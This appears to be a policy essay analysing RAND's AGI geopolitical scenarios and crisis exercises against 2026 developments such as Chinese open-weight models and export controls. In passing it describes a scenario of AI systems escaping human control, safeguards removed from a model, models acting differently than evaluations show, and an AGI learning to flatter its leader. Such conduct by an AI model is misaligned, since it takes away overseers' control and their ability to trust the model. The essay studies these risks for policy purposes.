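Pavel and colleagues picked the futures with the largest effects, even if those futures were unlikely. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in a foreword to a study of Pearl Harbor that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. They also argue, correctly, that a small chance of catastrophe can justify action. For example, a precaution that costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above one in a thousand, but the eight futures don't show whether the chance is that high.

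The eight futures have no probabilities attached because any numbers would have been guesses, and readers might have taken them too seriously. RAND uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related, and AGI seems a clear case.

Two of the eight futures strengthen the United States, but because the futures aren't assigned probabilities, this doesn't mean the United States has a one-in-four chance of benefiting. The grid may also leave out the most likely future. It has no column, for example, for AGI spreading gradually and leaving the balance of power much as it was.

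None of the eight futures shows AI stopping short of AGI for technical reasons, because the project assumed that AGI was possible. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, does include a plateau in AI capabilities among its possibilities. Özcan and colleagues built their five scenarios with morphological analysis, a method that combines several factors instead of only two.

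### Problems with the grid

Scenario planners usually build a grid from two uncertain causes, such as economic growth and the strictness of regulation. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) found in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that planners interpret even this method in significantly different ways. RAND's grid is unusual because it combines a cause with an effect.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are not independent. Cheaper training would let more actors build AGI and would also make it harder for the United States to dominate. In turn, a government that wants to dominate can use export controls to keep the number of developers small. Some of the eight combinations are therefore probably much easier to reach than others.

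The grid also can't support one of the project's main conclusions, that centralization is "perhaps the most crucial factor" in how AGI affects geopolitics. By design, all four outcomes appear in both rows, so the United States can gain or lose whether one actor leads or several do. The interviews are better evidence for the conclusion, though the experts called centralization critical without calling it the only thing that matters.

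Most of the interviewees were AI experts, and the researchers warn that this may have overemphasized technical matters and left blind spots in the scenarios. People who comment publicly on AI and geopolitics may also be more likely than most to think AI will transform geopolitics. Starting the interviews with RAND's drafts could have steered the discussion further, although the interviewers asked what the drafts had missed.

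The last column has a more basic problem. It is defined as covering futures in which AGI development stops before AGI exists and "therefore, has no impact on geopolitics". Yet in Mushroom Cloud Computing, a war starts because China fears an American lead in AGI. That is a major geopolitical impact, and it doesn't require anyone to finish building AGI. Mitre made the same point about instability. The Corked Bottle doesn't fit the definition either, since development continues in breach of the treaty.

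The AGI Coup is also oddly placed in the row where one actor leads, since several companies are racing in that scenario. The placement makes sense only if the AGIs that take over count as a single actor.

These mistakes do little harm if the futures are meant to start a discussion, but they would matter more if someone used the grid to compare centralized with decentralized development or to work out what stopping AGI would achieve.

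### Working backward from good outcomes

RAND had tried a very different approach a year earlier. On 12 June 2024 it held a one-day workshop in Washington with the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, policy experts and two former members of Congress. Lempert and colleagues describe the method as backcasting, in which participants begin in a future they would like to live in, then work out how the world got there. The organizers deliberately left out doomsday scenarios and existential risks from AGI.

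Both workshop futures were set in 2045. In Rising Choir, AI helps billions of people take part directly in political decisions, and each person has an average of two humanoid robots. In The Singularis, people with AI implants live happily alongside people without them, and everyone works about ten hours a week. Participants split into two groups and imagined that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how this came about. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed a representative of each group as if for a story about the book.

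The groups spent much of the morning criticizing the futures they had been given. In Rising Choir, for instance, the world economy grows to 20 times its earlier size, which would take growth of roughly 15% a year for two decades. Participants pointed out that new technology hasn't always raised productivity and that many workers would need retraining.

Over lunch they heard about earlier technological change, including the jobs that industrialization destroyed, the stock market bubbles that accompanied new inventions, and the monopolies of the late 19th century. In the afternoon they talked more broadly about institutions and regulation. They worried that a few companies would dominate AI and that governments lacked the expertise to regulate them.

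Lempert and colleagues think the history helped broaden the discussion. That is plausible, but the groups may instead have run out of objections by the afternoon. The workshop had no formal evaluation, and Lempert and colleagues suggest that future organizers compare groups that hear the historical cases with groups that don't.

The eight futures of 2025 also start from outcomes, in a sense, because the researchers needed a story that led to each column. But the columns are about national power, whereas the workshop was about what kind of life people would want. Backcasting is better at finding goals that a government might never consider, but worse at revealing dangers, particularly when the organizers have excluded the most serious ones. There may also be no realistic way to reach the future that people want.

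In Rising Choir, regulation and technical limits keep AI from ever becoming AGI, and people prosper anyway. The later grid, from 2025, has no such future. Both of its futures in which development supposedly halts are dangerous, one with a treaty that the great powers evade and the other with a war. Those two futures aren't evidence that stopping short of AGI must end badly, because RAND didn't include one in which it goes well.

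## What happens in the eight futures

The table below shows who develops AGI in each of RAND's eight futures and who ends up with more power. The first four come from the row of the grid in which several actors race closely, and the last four from the row in which one actor leads.

| Future | Who develops AGI | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies and labs in the United States, Europe, China and Japan | The United States and its allies |
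| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, about equally | China, which catches up |
| The Wild Frontier | Many countries, companies and other groups | Nonstate groups, at the expense of governments |
| The Corked Bottle | The United States and China, slowly and in breach of a treaty | Nobody clearly |
| The New '90s | American companies working closely with their government | The United States |
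| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in putting AGI to use | China |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AGIs themselves |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States is ahead when the crisis begins | Nobody |

In The AGI Coup, AI systems escape human control. The other seven futures are mainly about which people hold power.

### Two ways for the United States to gain

"Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" is the future that Pavel and colleagues think many policymakers and technologists hope for. Companies and labs in several countries, including China, develop AGI. The United States takes the lead because its companies, universities and armed forces adopt AGI faster than its rivals. It also works with its allies to deny China and Russia the chips and data needed to fully use their own breakthroughs. American and European regulators agree on a common approach, which lets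 companies deploy AGI quickly in both markets.

In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with the government. Other countries build it more than a year later and are years behind in using it. By then, American AGI has sped up research in materials science, biology and manufacturing, and the US economy and armed forces have grown stronger. The United States decides who else gets access to the best systems.

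The two futures diverge mainly because AI favors attackers in only one of them. In the coalition future, defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones, so many people can have it fairly safely. A hospital, for example, could use AGI to fight off hackers cheaply. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. Widespread access would help attackers most, so the government takes direct control of development.

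Whether AI favors attack also depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose an AGI finds a flaw in the software that controls thousands of water pumps and writes a working fix within the hour. The pumps become safer if their operators install the fix that day, but if they take six months, anyone with a similar AGI can attack the pumps in the meantime. A government could therefore make the coalition future more likely by helping operators install fixes faster.

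The two futures also differ greatly in how much the United States needs its allies. In the coalition future it needs them badly, because it doesn't control the semiconductor supply chain alone. Pavel and colleagues mention US cooperation with Japan and South Korea on chip exports to China as a model. A serious quarrel between allies could let China buy what it needs. In The New '90s, the United States depends far less on other countries and can act alone. That independence looks like the harder assumption to satisfy, since Taiwan dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and building factories elsewhere takes years.

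Both futures require AGI to do what its developers intend. The coalition future also requires AGI to make money, because private companies pay for most American AI development. If AGI were unprofitable, the US government would have to invest much more. The New '90s instead requires that AGI not undermine the legitimacy of the American state.

Pavel and colleagues compare the coalition future to the internet, which the United States developed, shared with its allies first, and kept a leading role in governing even after everyone else had it. They also mention the Cold War semiconductor industry and the Space Race. The Space Race is an odd choice because they cite it as a case in which competition prevented either side from controlling space alone, which is closer to the Cold War 2 future.

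They admit that the analogies for The New '90s are weaker. One is the position of the United States after the Cold War, and another is Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution. Britain's lead brought it global power, but Germany and the United States had caught up in much of industry by the end of the 19th century. If AGI speeds up research as much as The New '90s requires, rivals might catch up far sooner or the leader might pull away for good, and the British analogy doesn't help much in deciding which.

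### Why the cost of AGI matters

In Cold War 2, the United States and China try to deny each other research and resources, but both end up with roughly equivalent AGI. The United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Each country puts AGI into drones, submarines and cyber weapons, and tries to lock other countries into using its systems. Disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea raise the risk of an accidental clash, and the rivalry makes it hard to cooperate on safety.

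In The Wild Frontier, AGI spreads to many governments, companies and nonstate groups, including criminals. Some of them build superintelligence with few precautions. People use AGI for tasks too complicated for anyone to check properly, and some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Dealing with all of this at once drains governments' resources and weakens both the United States and its adversaries.

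Pavel and colleagues distinguish these futures mainly by how expensive AGI is to build. In Cold War 2, it takes so much money, computing power and energy that only large companies and states can build it. In The Wild Frontier, it is cheap and easy to build. But their story for The Wild Frontier also includes the theft of model weights and their publication by developers, and either could happen even if AGI were very expensive to build.

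The cost of training an AGI is different from the cost of running a copy. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on training and then publishes the weights. Anyone can download them for almost nothing, but still needs computers to run the model. If one copy needs $50,000 of hardware, a criminal gang can afford it. If it needs $50 million, most users will be governments and large companies, and the world will look more like Cold War 2. The Wild Frontier can therefore happen even if training is expensive, as long as somebody lets the weights out and copies are cheap to run.

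The analogy for Cold War 2 is the original Cold War, when technological progress and military competition were closely linked. For The Wild Frontier, Pavel and colleagues suggest cyber operations, in which many groups can already do harm, and the fears of nuclear proliferation that followed China's first test in 1964. Those fears were exaggerated, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. One reason the number is so low is that making the material for a bomb takes large plants that are hard to hide. The cyber analogy seems better, because model weights are files that anyone with a copy can pass on.

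### A treaty that both sides break

The Corked Bottle begins with an accident, such as a large-scale AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. The shock leads governments, including those of the United States and China, to sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitoring of data centers. Both countries then keep developing AGI in breach of the treaty, though more slowly than before.

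Each country watches the other for signs of cheating, such as sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth. Pavel and colleagues call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by cheating. Both also struggle to test AGI well enough to trust it with military tasks. The treaty does at least keep AGI away from terrorists and other nonstate groups.

This outcome depends on the accident happening early enough. If AGI had already spread, as it does in The Wild Frontier, a treaty between governments would come too late. AGI would also have to stay expensive or difficult to build, because monitors can watch a few dozen giant data centers but not thousands of small projects. The accident would have to be serious enough to frighten the leaders of both countries, and they would have to agree on its cause.

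The analogies are the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers limited the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping their own, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Pavel and colleagues use the 1987 treaty to show that rivals can sign an arms control agreement and still keep developing weapons. That is true, but the United States and the Soviet Union also destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it, with inspectors on site. This makes the treaty a poor match for an agreement with patchy verification. If anything, it suggests that an AGI treaty with good inspections could work much better than the one in this future.

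According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents in September 2026, and had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. These small steps make a joint response to an accident more plausible, but they give little indication of whether either country would let inspectors into its data centers.

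### When AGI favors authoritarian governments

In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits authoritarian states. China uses it to identify dissidents, control information and replace low-skilled workers. It also gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. The United States suffers from disinformation, unemployment and unrest. It tries to stop depending on Chinese factories, but this slows its economy and strains relations with allies that trade heavily with China.

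In this future, China leads in using AGI but may not have been the first to build it. That makes it an example of what Mitre calls a systemic shift in power, but also an awkward fit for a row of the grid about who leads development.

Pavel and colleagues give several reasons why AGI might favor authoritarian governments. It could process enough data to overcome some of the inefficiency of central planning, and it could extend the surveillance that China already carries out. Democracies might adopt it more slowly because of privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation. AGI could also solve the "dictator's dilemma", which is that subordinates tell a dictator what he wants to hear. Pavel and colleagues think an AGI could give reliable advice because it would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful".

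This last argument is the weakest. AGI isn't inherently loyal, and Pavel and colleagues treat alignment as a challenge in all eight futures. Loyalty and truthfulness can also conflict. Engineers who fear the leader may train the AGI to avoid unwelcome answers, and an AGI that learns from the leader's approval may learn to flatter. Even an honest AGI would depend on information from officials. If provincial governors exaggerate their harvests, it might catch them by checking satellite images, but it would find it harder to tell whether an army unit would obey orders in a crisis.

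A dictator would also need to know that the AGI was loyal. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns American companies that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. A Chinese leader would have much the same problem with a model built by Chinese engineers. If somebody developed a truthful AI adviser, elected leaders could use it too.

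The case based on surveillance is stronger. An AGI doesn't need to give wise advice to help the police find dissidents, and the police can tolerate many mistakes if the government doesn't mind arresting innocent people. Such surveillance would help the regime stay in power, but it wouldn't necessarily make China richer or stronger abroad.

Pavel and colleagues compare this future to Western fears during the Cold War that Soviet central planning would outperform market economies. They acknowledge that those fears were unfounded. The analogy works only if AGI supplies what Soviet planners lacked, so it illustrates that assumption but gives little evidence for it.

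### When China fears falling behind

Mushroom Cloud Computing begins much like The New '90s, with the United States moving ahead in AI and its export controls denying China advanced chips. America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it in The New '90s, but in this future Chinese leaders fear that their country will fall behind permanently and turn to force while they still can, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. RAND labels this future "War" in its grid, although the story is mostly about the pressures that lead to war.

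The same American policies could therefore lead to either future, depending on whether China gives in. Perceptions could drive the conflict whatever AGI can really do, as in Mitre's account of instability, so the United States might provoke an attack by boasting of a lead it doesn't have.

The main analogy is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Facing economic sanctions and what it saw as encirclement, the Japanese government decided that war was better than decline. Pavel and colleagues point out that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated with the world economy, including the supply chains for critical technology. They think both differences might restrain Chinese leaders, but perhaps not enough if those leaders believed AGI would decide their country's long-term power.

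The comparison between oil and chips also has limits. Japan needed imported oil to keep its navy at sea, and its stocks were running down, whereas China can keep using the chips it has, make less advanced ones, and look for ways around the controls. Japan could also hope to capture oil fields. Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign equipment and could easily be damaged in a war, so an invasion might deny chips to the United States without giving China many.

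Pavel and colleagues also cite the 2003 US invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities. Both show that states will take risks to stop a rival from getting a dangerous technology. But in both cases the attacker was much stronger than its target, which had no nuclear weapons, so they are better precedents for an American attack on a weaker country's AGI project than for a Chinese attack on the leading country's. The invasion of Iraq does support the point about perceptions, because Iraq turned out not to have the weapons the United States had cited as a reason for war.

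This future also depends on export controls working. If China can develop advanced AI despite them, its leaders have less reason to risk a war. Pavel and colleagues think AGI would then probably spread to many actors, which brings other dangers.

### Chinese models in American companies

Some of the futures depend on trends that should already be visible, so events in 2026 provide some evidence about the assumptions on cost, chips and the spread of models. That evidence is limited because current models don't meet RAND's strictest definition of AGI, and governments might guard AGI more closely than they guard today's AI.

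An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so others can download, change and run it on their own computers. The House committees' report, published in November 2026, found that American companies were increasingly using Chinese open-weight models. The models are cheap and easy to customize, and perform nearly as well as the best American ones. The committees also found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

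IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

A Chinese open-weight model makes The Wild Frontier more plausible. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says that users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

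One real attack already fits RAND's story of nonstate groups with new capabilities. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports say the attacker used a DeepSeek model with an open-source hacking tool built by Chinese developers. It isn't clear how much the model added, since hackers broke into banks long before they had AI.

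The same facts make The New '90s less plausible. That future requires foreign developers to be more than a year behind, but Zhipu took five months to match a restricted American model in one of the most dangerous skills. Zhipu may be further behind in other areas. The US government could still impose tighter controls, but it has so far left most decisions about releasing models to the companies rather than taking the direct control that Pavel and colleagues describe.

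Training the best Chinese models still seems expensive, though. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidized computing power. This supports the Cold War 2 scenario, in which only large companies and states can afford to build AGI. In 2026, a few well-funded developers train the models and thousands of users get them cheaply or for free, two conditions that Pavel and colleagues put in different futures.

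The evidence for the coalition future is mixed. That future requires American companies to adopt AI quickly, and they are doing so. But Pavel and colleagues also expect the benefits of adoption to encourage further investment in American AI. Companies that run free Chinese models don't pay American developers for the tasks those models do, and they may not invest the savings in American AI. If enough companies use these models, American labs will have less revenue to invest.

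Chinese influence through AI, which matters in both Cold War 2 and Authoritarian Advantage, also looks more plausible. According to the committees, China's State Council has ordered that an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" be built. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of using cheap exports to create lasting dependence. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

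The strength of that dependence is less clear. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models could take years and cost taxpayers billions, as it did with equipment from the telecoms company Huawei. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it after the developer changes the license for later versions. Finding the models may be the harder problem, since people can rename them and build them into other products.

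The two committee chairs are Republicans who want to reduce the use of Chinese AI, which may have influenced their report. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. But the adoption figures come from Airbnb and DoorDash, which had little reason to exaggerate.

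### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might send a leading model a million difficult questions, collect the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This can save much of the computing power the developer would otherwise have spent working out how to solve the problems. The technique is common, but American companies' terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

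In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

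Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress in closing the gap. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

If the US official is right, China's position depends on access to American models. American companies could then restore their lead by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models for internal use, which would make The New '90s more plausible. If distillation is only one factor, China could keep up without it, which would make Cold War 2 more plausible. The second view seems more likely because Chinese developers have large engineering teams and publish good research of their own, but outsiders can't easily measure how much a model owes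 to distillation.

Distillation could make chip controls less effective at holding China back, Reuters notes, because it lets Chinese developers build on their American rivals' capabilities. AsiaOne still credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead so far, while Chinese companies look for workarounds. This partial success fits the coalition future and Cold War 2 better than The New '90s, which depends on the controls working well, or The Wild Frontier, in which they fail.

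Distillation also makes Mushroom Cloud Computing a little less plausible, because a country that can learn from its rival's models is less likely to fear permanent exclusion. A successful American crackdown on distillation could reverse this. Washington should consider how China would interpret a crackdown that coincided with tighter chip controls.

Distillation doesn't offer much support for a future in which China leads development. A developer can use it to approach a stronger model's performance, but needs other methods to get far ahead. Distillation could help a country that wins by adopting AI widely, as China does in Authoritarian Advantage.

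### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for large models, AI agents and computing clusters, in Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). The ministry accepted public comments until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters have to register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad.

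Under the draft, China would prohibit some technology exports and restrict others by requiring a license. For example, it would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities, according to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua. The prohibitions would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

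Foreigners could still use Chinese AI in most of the ways they do now. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and open-source releases of controlled technology would get a license almost automatically. Restricted models would remain available abroad through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Installing a restricted model on foreign servers would count as a technology export, though Chinese companies would get easier treatment if they used their own cloud services.

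Open releases have continued under the temporary rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, reports that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The rules have so far done little to make The Wild Frontier less plausible, but they give the Chinese government a way to stop future releases. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing did this before anyone released an AGI, the world would move from The Wild Frontier towards Cold War 2, although Beijing couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

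The draft as a whole resembles Cold War 2. In that future, the United States and China withhold sensitive technology from each other while trying to get the rest of the world to use their systems. China would guard its most sensitive work and keep its commercial products widely available. The United States already restricts chips, and the House committees want it to build up American open models.

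The controls also give slight support to The Corked Bottle. Xie and Huang quote a ministry spokesperson who said that nonstate groups could use some of these technologies to endanger everyone, and that China wants to work with other countries on the risks of proliferation and loss of control. Governments often give high-minded reasons for export controls, and China also has obvious commercial and military motives. But a ban on exporting AI that writes malware is at least consistent with the stated aim, and a treaty might start with that subject.

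### The conclusions Pavel and colleagues draw

At the end of their report, Pavel and colleagues name six factors that they think determine how AGI will affect geopolitics:

- the degree of centralization
- competition between the United States and China
- the relationship between governments and private companies
- the capacity to govern AI internationally
- the difficulty of aligning AGI with human goals
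- economic and social disruption

The list is reasonable, but it omits the balance between attack and defense, which is the main reason the coalition future differs from The New '90s. It includes the cost of AGI only as part of centralization, even though evidence from 2026 suggests that training can stay centralized while use spreads widely. A government that tracked only the number of leading developers would miss that spread.

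RAND's point about governance is also questionable. It cites the coalition future as evidence that good governance depends on trust between major powers, but in that future the United States and Europe trust each other and work together to exclude China. This shows what allies can do and provides little evidence about how to govern AGI with a rival.

Pavel and colleagues say they offer no specific policy recommendations based on the assumptions in their scenarios, but they do draw three implications for policymakers. The United States should invest in keeping its lead in AI research, development and talent, it should build resilient alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, and it may need robust safety and alignment protocols whichever future it faces. These are arguably too general to count as specific recommendations, since none has a budget or a deadline, but they clearly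 favor some policies over others.

The value of investing in an American lead, building alliances, and doing safety work varies across the futures. Investing in an American lead helps in the coalition future and The New '90s, but in Mushroom Cloud Computing a growing lead frightens China. Alliances are essential to the coalition future and much less important in The New '90s. Safety work is useful in the widest range of futures, since even the two that favor the United States require AGI to do what its developers intend. It would help least in The Wild Frontier, where some developers would ignore safety protocols, although more of them would adopt cheap and easy methods than expensive ones.

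## Crisis exercises on rivalry with China

The eight futures describe where AGI might take the world over many years. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants face a single crisis along the way and have to advise the US president. RAND runs the exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential. RAND's Rich Girven wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises over the previous year, using nine scenarios. Two of the scenarios, Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, are mainly about rivalry with China.

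### How an exercise works

A Day After AGI exercise is a tabletop exercise, in which 10 to 16 people talk through an imagined situation together. It takes two hours and requires no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on an exercise about rogue AI agents, describes the format most fully.

Participants usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where the president's senior security advisers agree on what to recommend. One person might be the secretary of state and another the Treasury secretary. RAND wants only light role-play, in which participants represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who has held the job. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. In some other sessions, people take part as themselves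 and draw on their own experience.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and takes questions. Participants then discuss what the United States should try to achieve and consider options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the group repeats the process. The facilitator then asks participants what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

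RAND sets each crisis 12 to 18 months in the future because AI is improving so quickly. Unless told otherwise, participants assume that technology, politics and foreign relations are much as they are today. This saves them from learning about an imaginary world, but the assumption about technology is doubtful, given how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been growing. By the date of the crisis, both attackers and defenders could have much better AI than the participants have in mind.

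### From notes to playbooks

A notetaker records what participants ask for, as well as needs that they imply without stating. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and draw up three lists:

- Key issues are the judgments on which participants' advice depended, such as who was responsible for an attack.
- Capabilities are things that participants wanted the government to be able to do.
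- Playbooks are response plans that the government would write before a crisis.

In an invented example, a group spends 20 minutes arguing about whether a company's new model is as powerful as the company says. The key issue is whether the claim is true, and the missing capability might be a government team that can test a new model within days. The playbook would specify who calls the company, how the team gets access to the model, and who receives the results.

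The analysts have to use their own judgment, especially about needs that nobody stated. One analyst might conclude from an argument that the government lacks engineers, and another that it lacks the legal power to demand access. RAND could find out how much their judgment affects the lists by having two analysts draw them up separately.

### Why RAND rehearses crises

Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI could be very large but that nobody knows what form they will take. They therefore think US policy on AGI will probably develop mainly in response to crises and other incidents, rather than in advance. The government can still prepare by building capabilities and writing plans that might be useful in several different crises.

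This seems to be how governments often behave. Washington and Moscow set up their direct hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages traveled between them. But it doesn't follow that governments should leave most decisions until a crisis. A good response plan won't recover the stolen weights of a dangerous model, for example, so the government needs to have improved security before the theft.

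The short format lets RAND repeat an exercise with many kinds of people, which it considers valuable when nobody is an expert on the problem. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page lists policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners among the intended users. Girven counted more than 1,400 "player hours" over the 52 runs, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour run. However, each turn gets an hour at most, including the briefing, so a group has time to discover what it doesn't know but rarely enough to work out a good plan.

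### The older Day After exercises

RAND adapted the format from a method it developed in the early 1990s. *“The Day After...” Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Teams had to work out a response to scenarios in which someone had used a nuclear weapon against the United States, its allies or another country.

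RAND next applied the method to cyberattacks, which most senior officials knew little about. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995, revising it as it went. Participants came from government and the telecommunications and information systems industries. In the scenario, set around the year 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and comes into conflict with the United States and its allies. Participants soon realized that computer networks in the United States could be as vulnerable as those near the battlefield.

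They widely agreed that someone in the Executive Office of the President should lead the response to this threat. They disagreed about how far to combine domestic law enforcement with foreign intelligence. Combining them would have made it easier to trace attackers but weakened a long-standing protection for civil liberties.

Molander and colleagues also looked for a consensus on how serious the threat was and didn't find one. However, participants' views of the size of the problem almost always moved in the same direction during the exercise. Similarly, the more time the researchers spent on the subject, the more hard problems they saw.

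That shift may have happened because participants learned about real weaknesses they had overlooked, or simply because a vivid crisis made the danger feel more likely. An exercise can't easily separate these explanations, because the people who run it choose both the facts and the story. The AGI exercises have the same problem.

### Two Moonshots

RAND ran Two Moonshots six times and published the results in October 2025 in the first report of the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Six runs of the usual size would have 60 to 96 places for participants.

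In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. The Apollo program cost somewhat more in today's money, but it took more than a decade. In the second turn, a leading US company asks for direct government support because its AI has crossed a performance threshold that the company considers AGI.

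In both turns, officials must judge a technical claim with little time to check it. China's 12-month target might reflect a breakthrough, or Chinese leaders might have set a deadline that their engineers do not know how to meet. Intelligence agencies could look for supporting evidence, such as large purchases of chips or new power lines to data centers. The US company's claim should be easier to test because the government can ask for access to the model, but a company that wants government money has a reason to exaggerate.

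Participants emphasized that the government needs enough capable staff to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for dealing with the companies that develop it, which could allow the government to work more closely with them as the technology becomes more powerful.

Participants debated what was holding back American companies. Many favored capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also identified opportunities to give AI labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. New power plants usually take years to build, so looser energy rules might do little to answer a 12-month Chinese program. Classified data would be available sooner, but a model trained on it might reveal secrets to its users and would become a more attractive target for spies.

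Participants disagreed mainly about what the United States would lose if China got AGI first. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a confrontation with China more likely. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last.

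Participants also differed on how to weigh the Chinese threat against threats to humanity. Those who put less weight on threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or working against China's progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Better intelligence would settle only part of this dispute, because participants who agree on every probability can still give the president opposite advice if they weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose everyone agrees that a crash program would cut the chance of China getting AGI first from 40% to 30%, but would raise the chance of a catastrophic accident from 5% to 8%. A participant who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support the program, while one who thinks the accident would be five times as bad should oppose it.

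Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. The government probably has months to decide how to use a system about as useful as a good analyst, but a delay of a few weeks might matter a great deal if the system can rapidly design a better version of itself.

### When companies announced AGI

Something like the second turn happened in September 2026, less than a year after RAND published the report. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Neither offered a definition of AGI or a test for it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

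Participants were right to want better ways of checking such claims, because an AI system's test score can depend on the software used to run it. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system has to work out the rules and goals of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

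An official who saw only one score might conclude that Astra still had serious gaps or that it had mastered the test, depending on which score it was. Neither score would show whether the model could run a research program or break into a military network. A government team would need to run its own tests of the abilities that matter for security, using the best software available, as a capable user or an adversary would.

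CNAS recommends that US policymakers develop a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. It also recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This exercise would go beyond Two Moonshots by requiring participants to consider how China might respond.

### Cyber Surprise and Claude Mythos Preview

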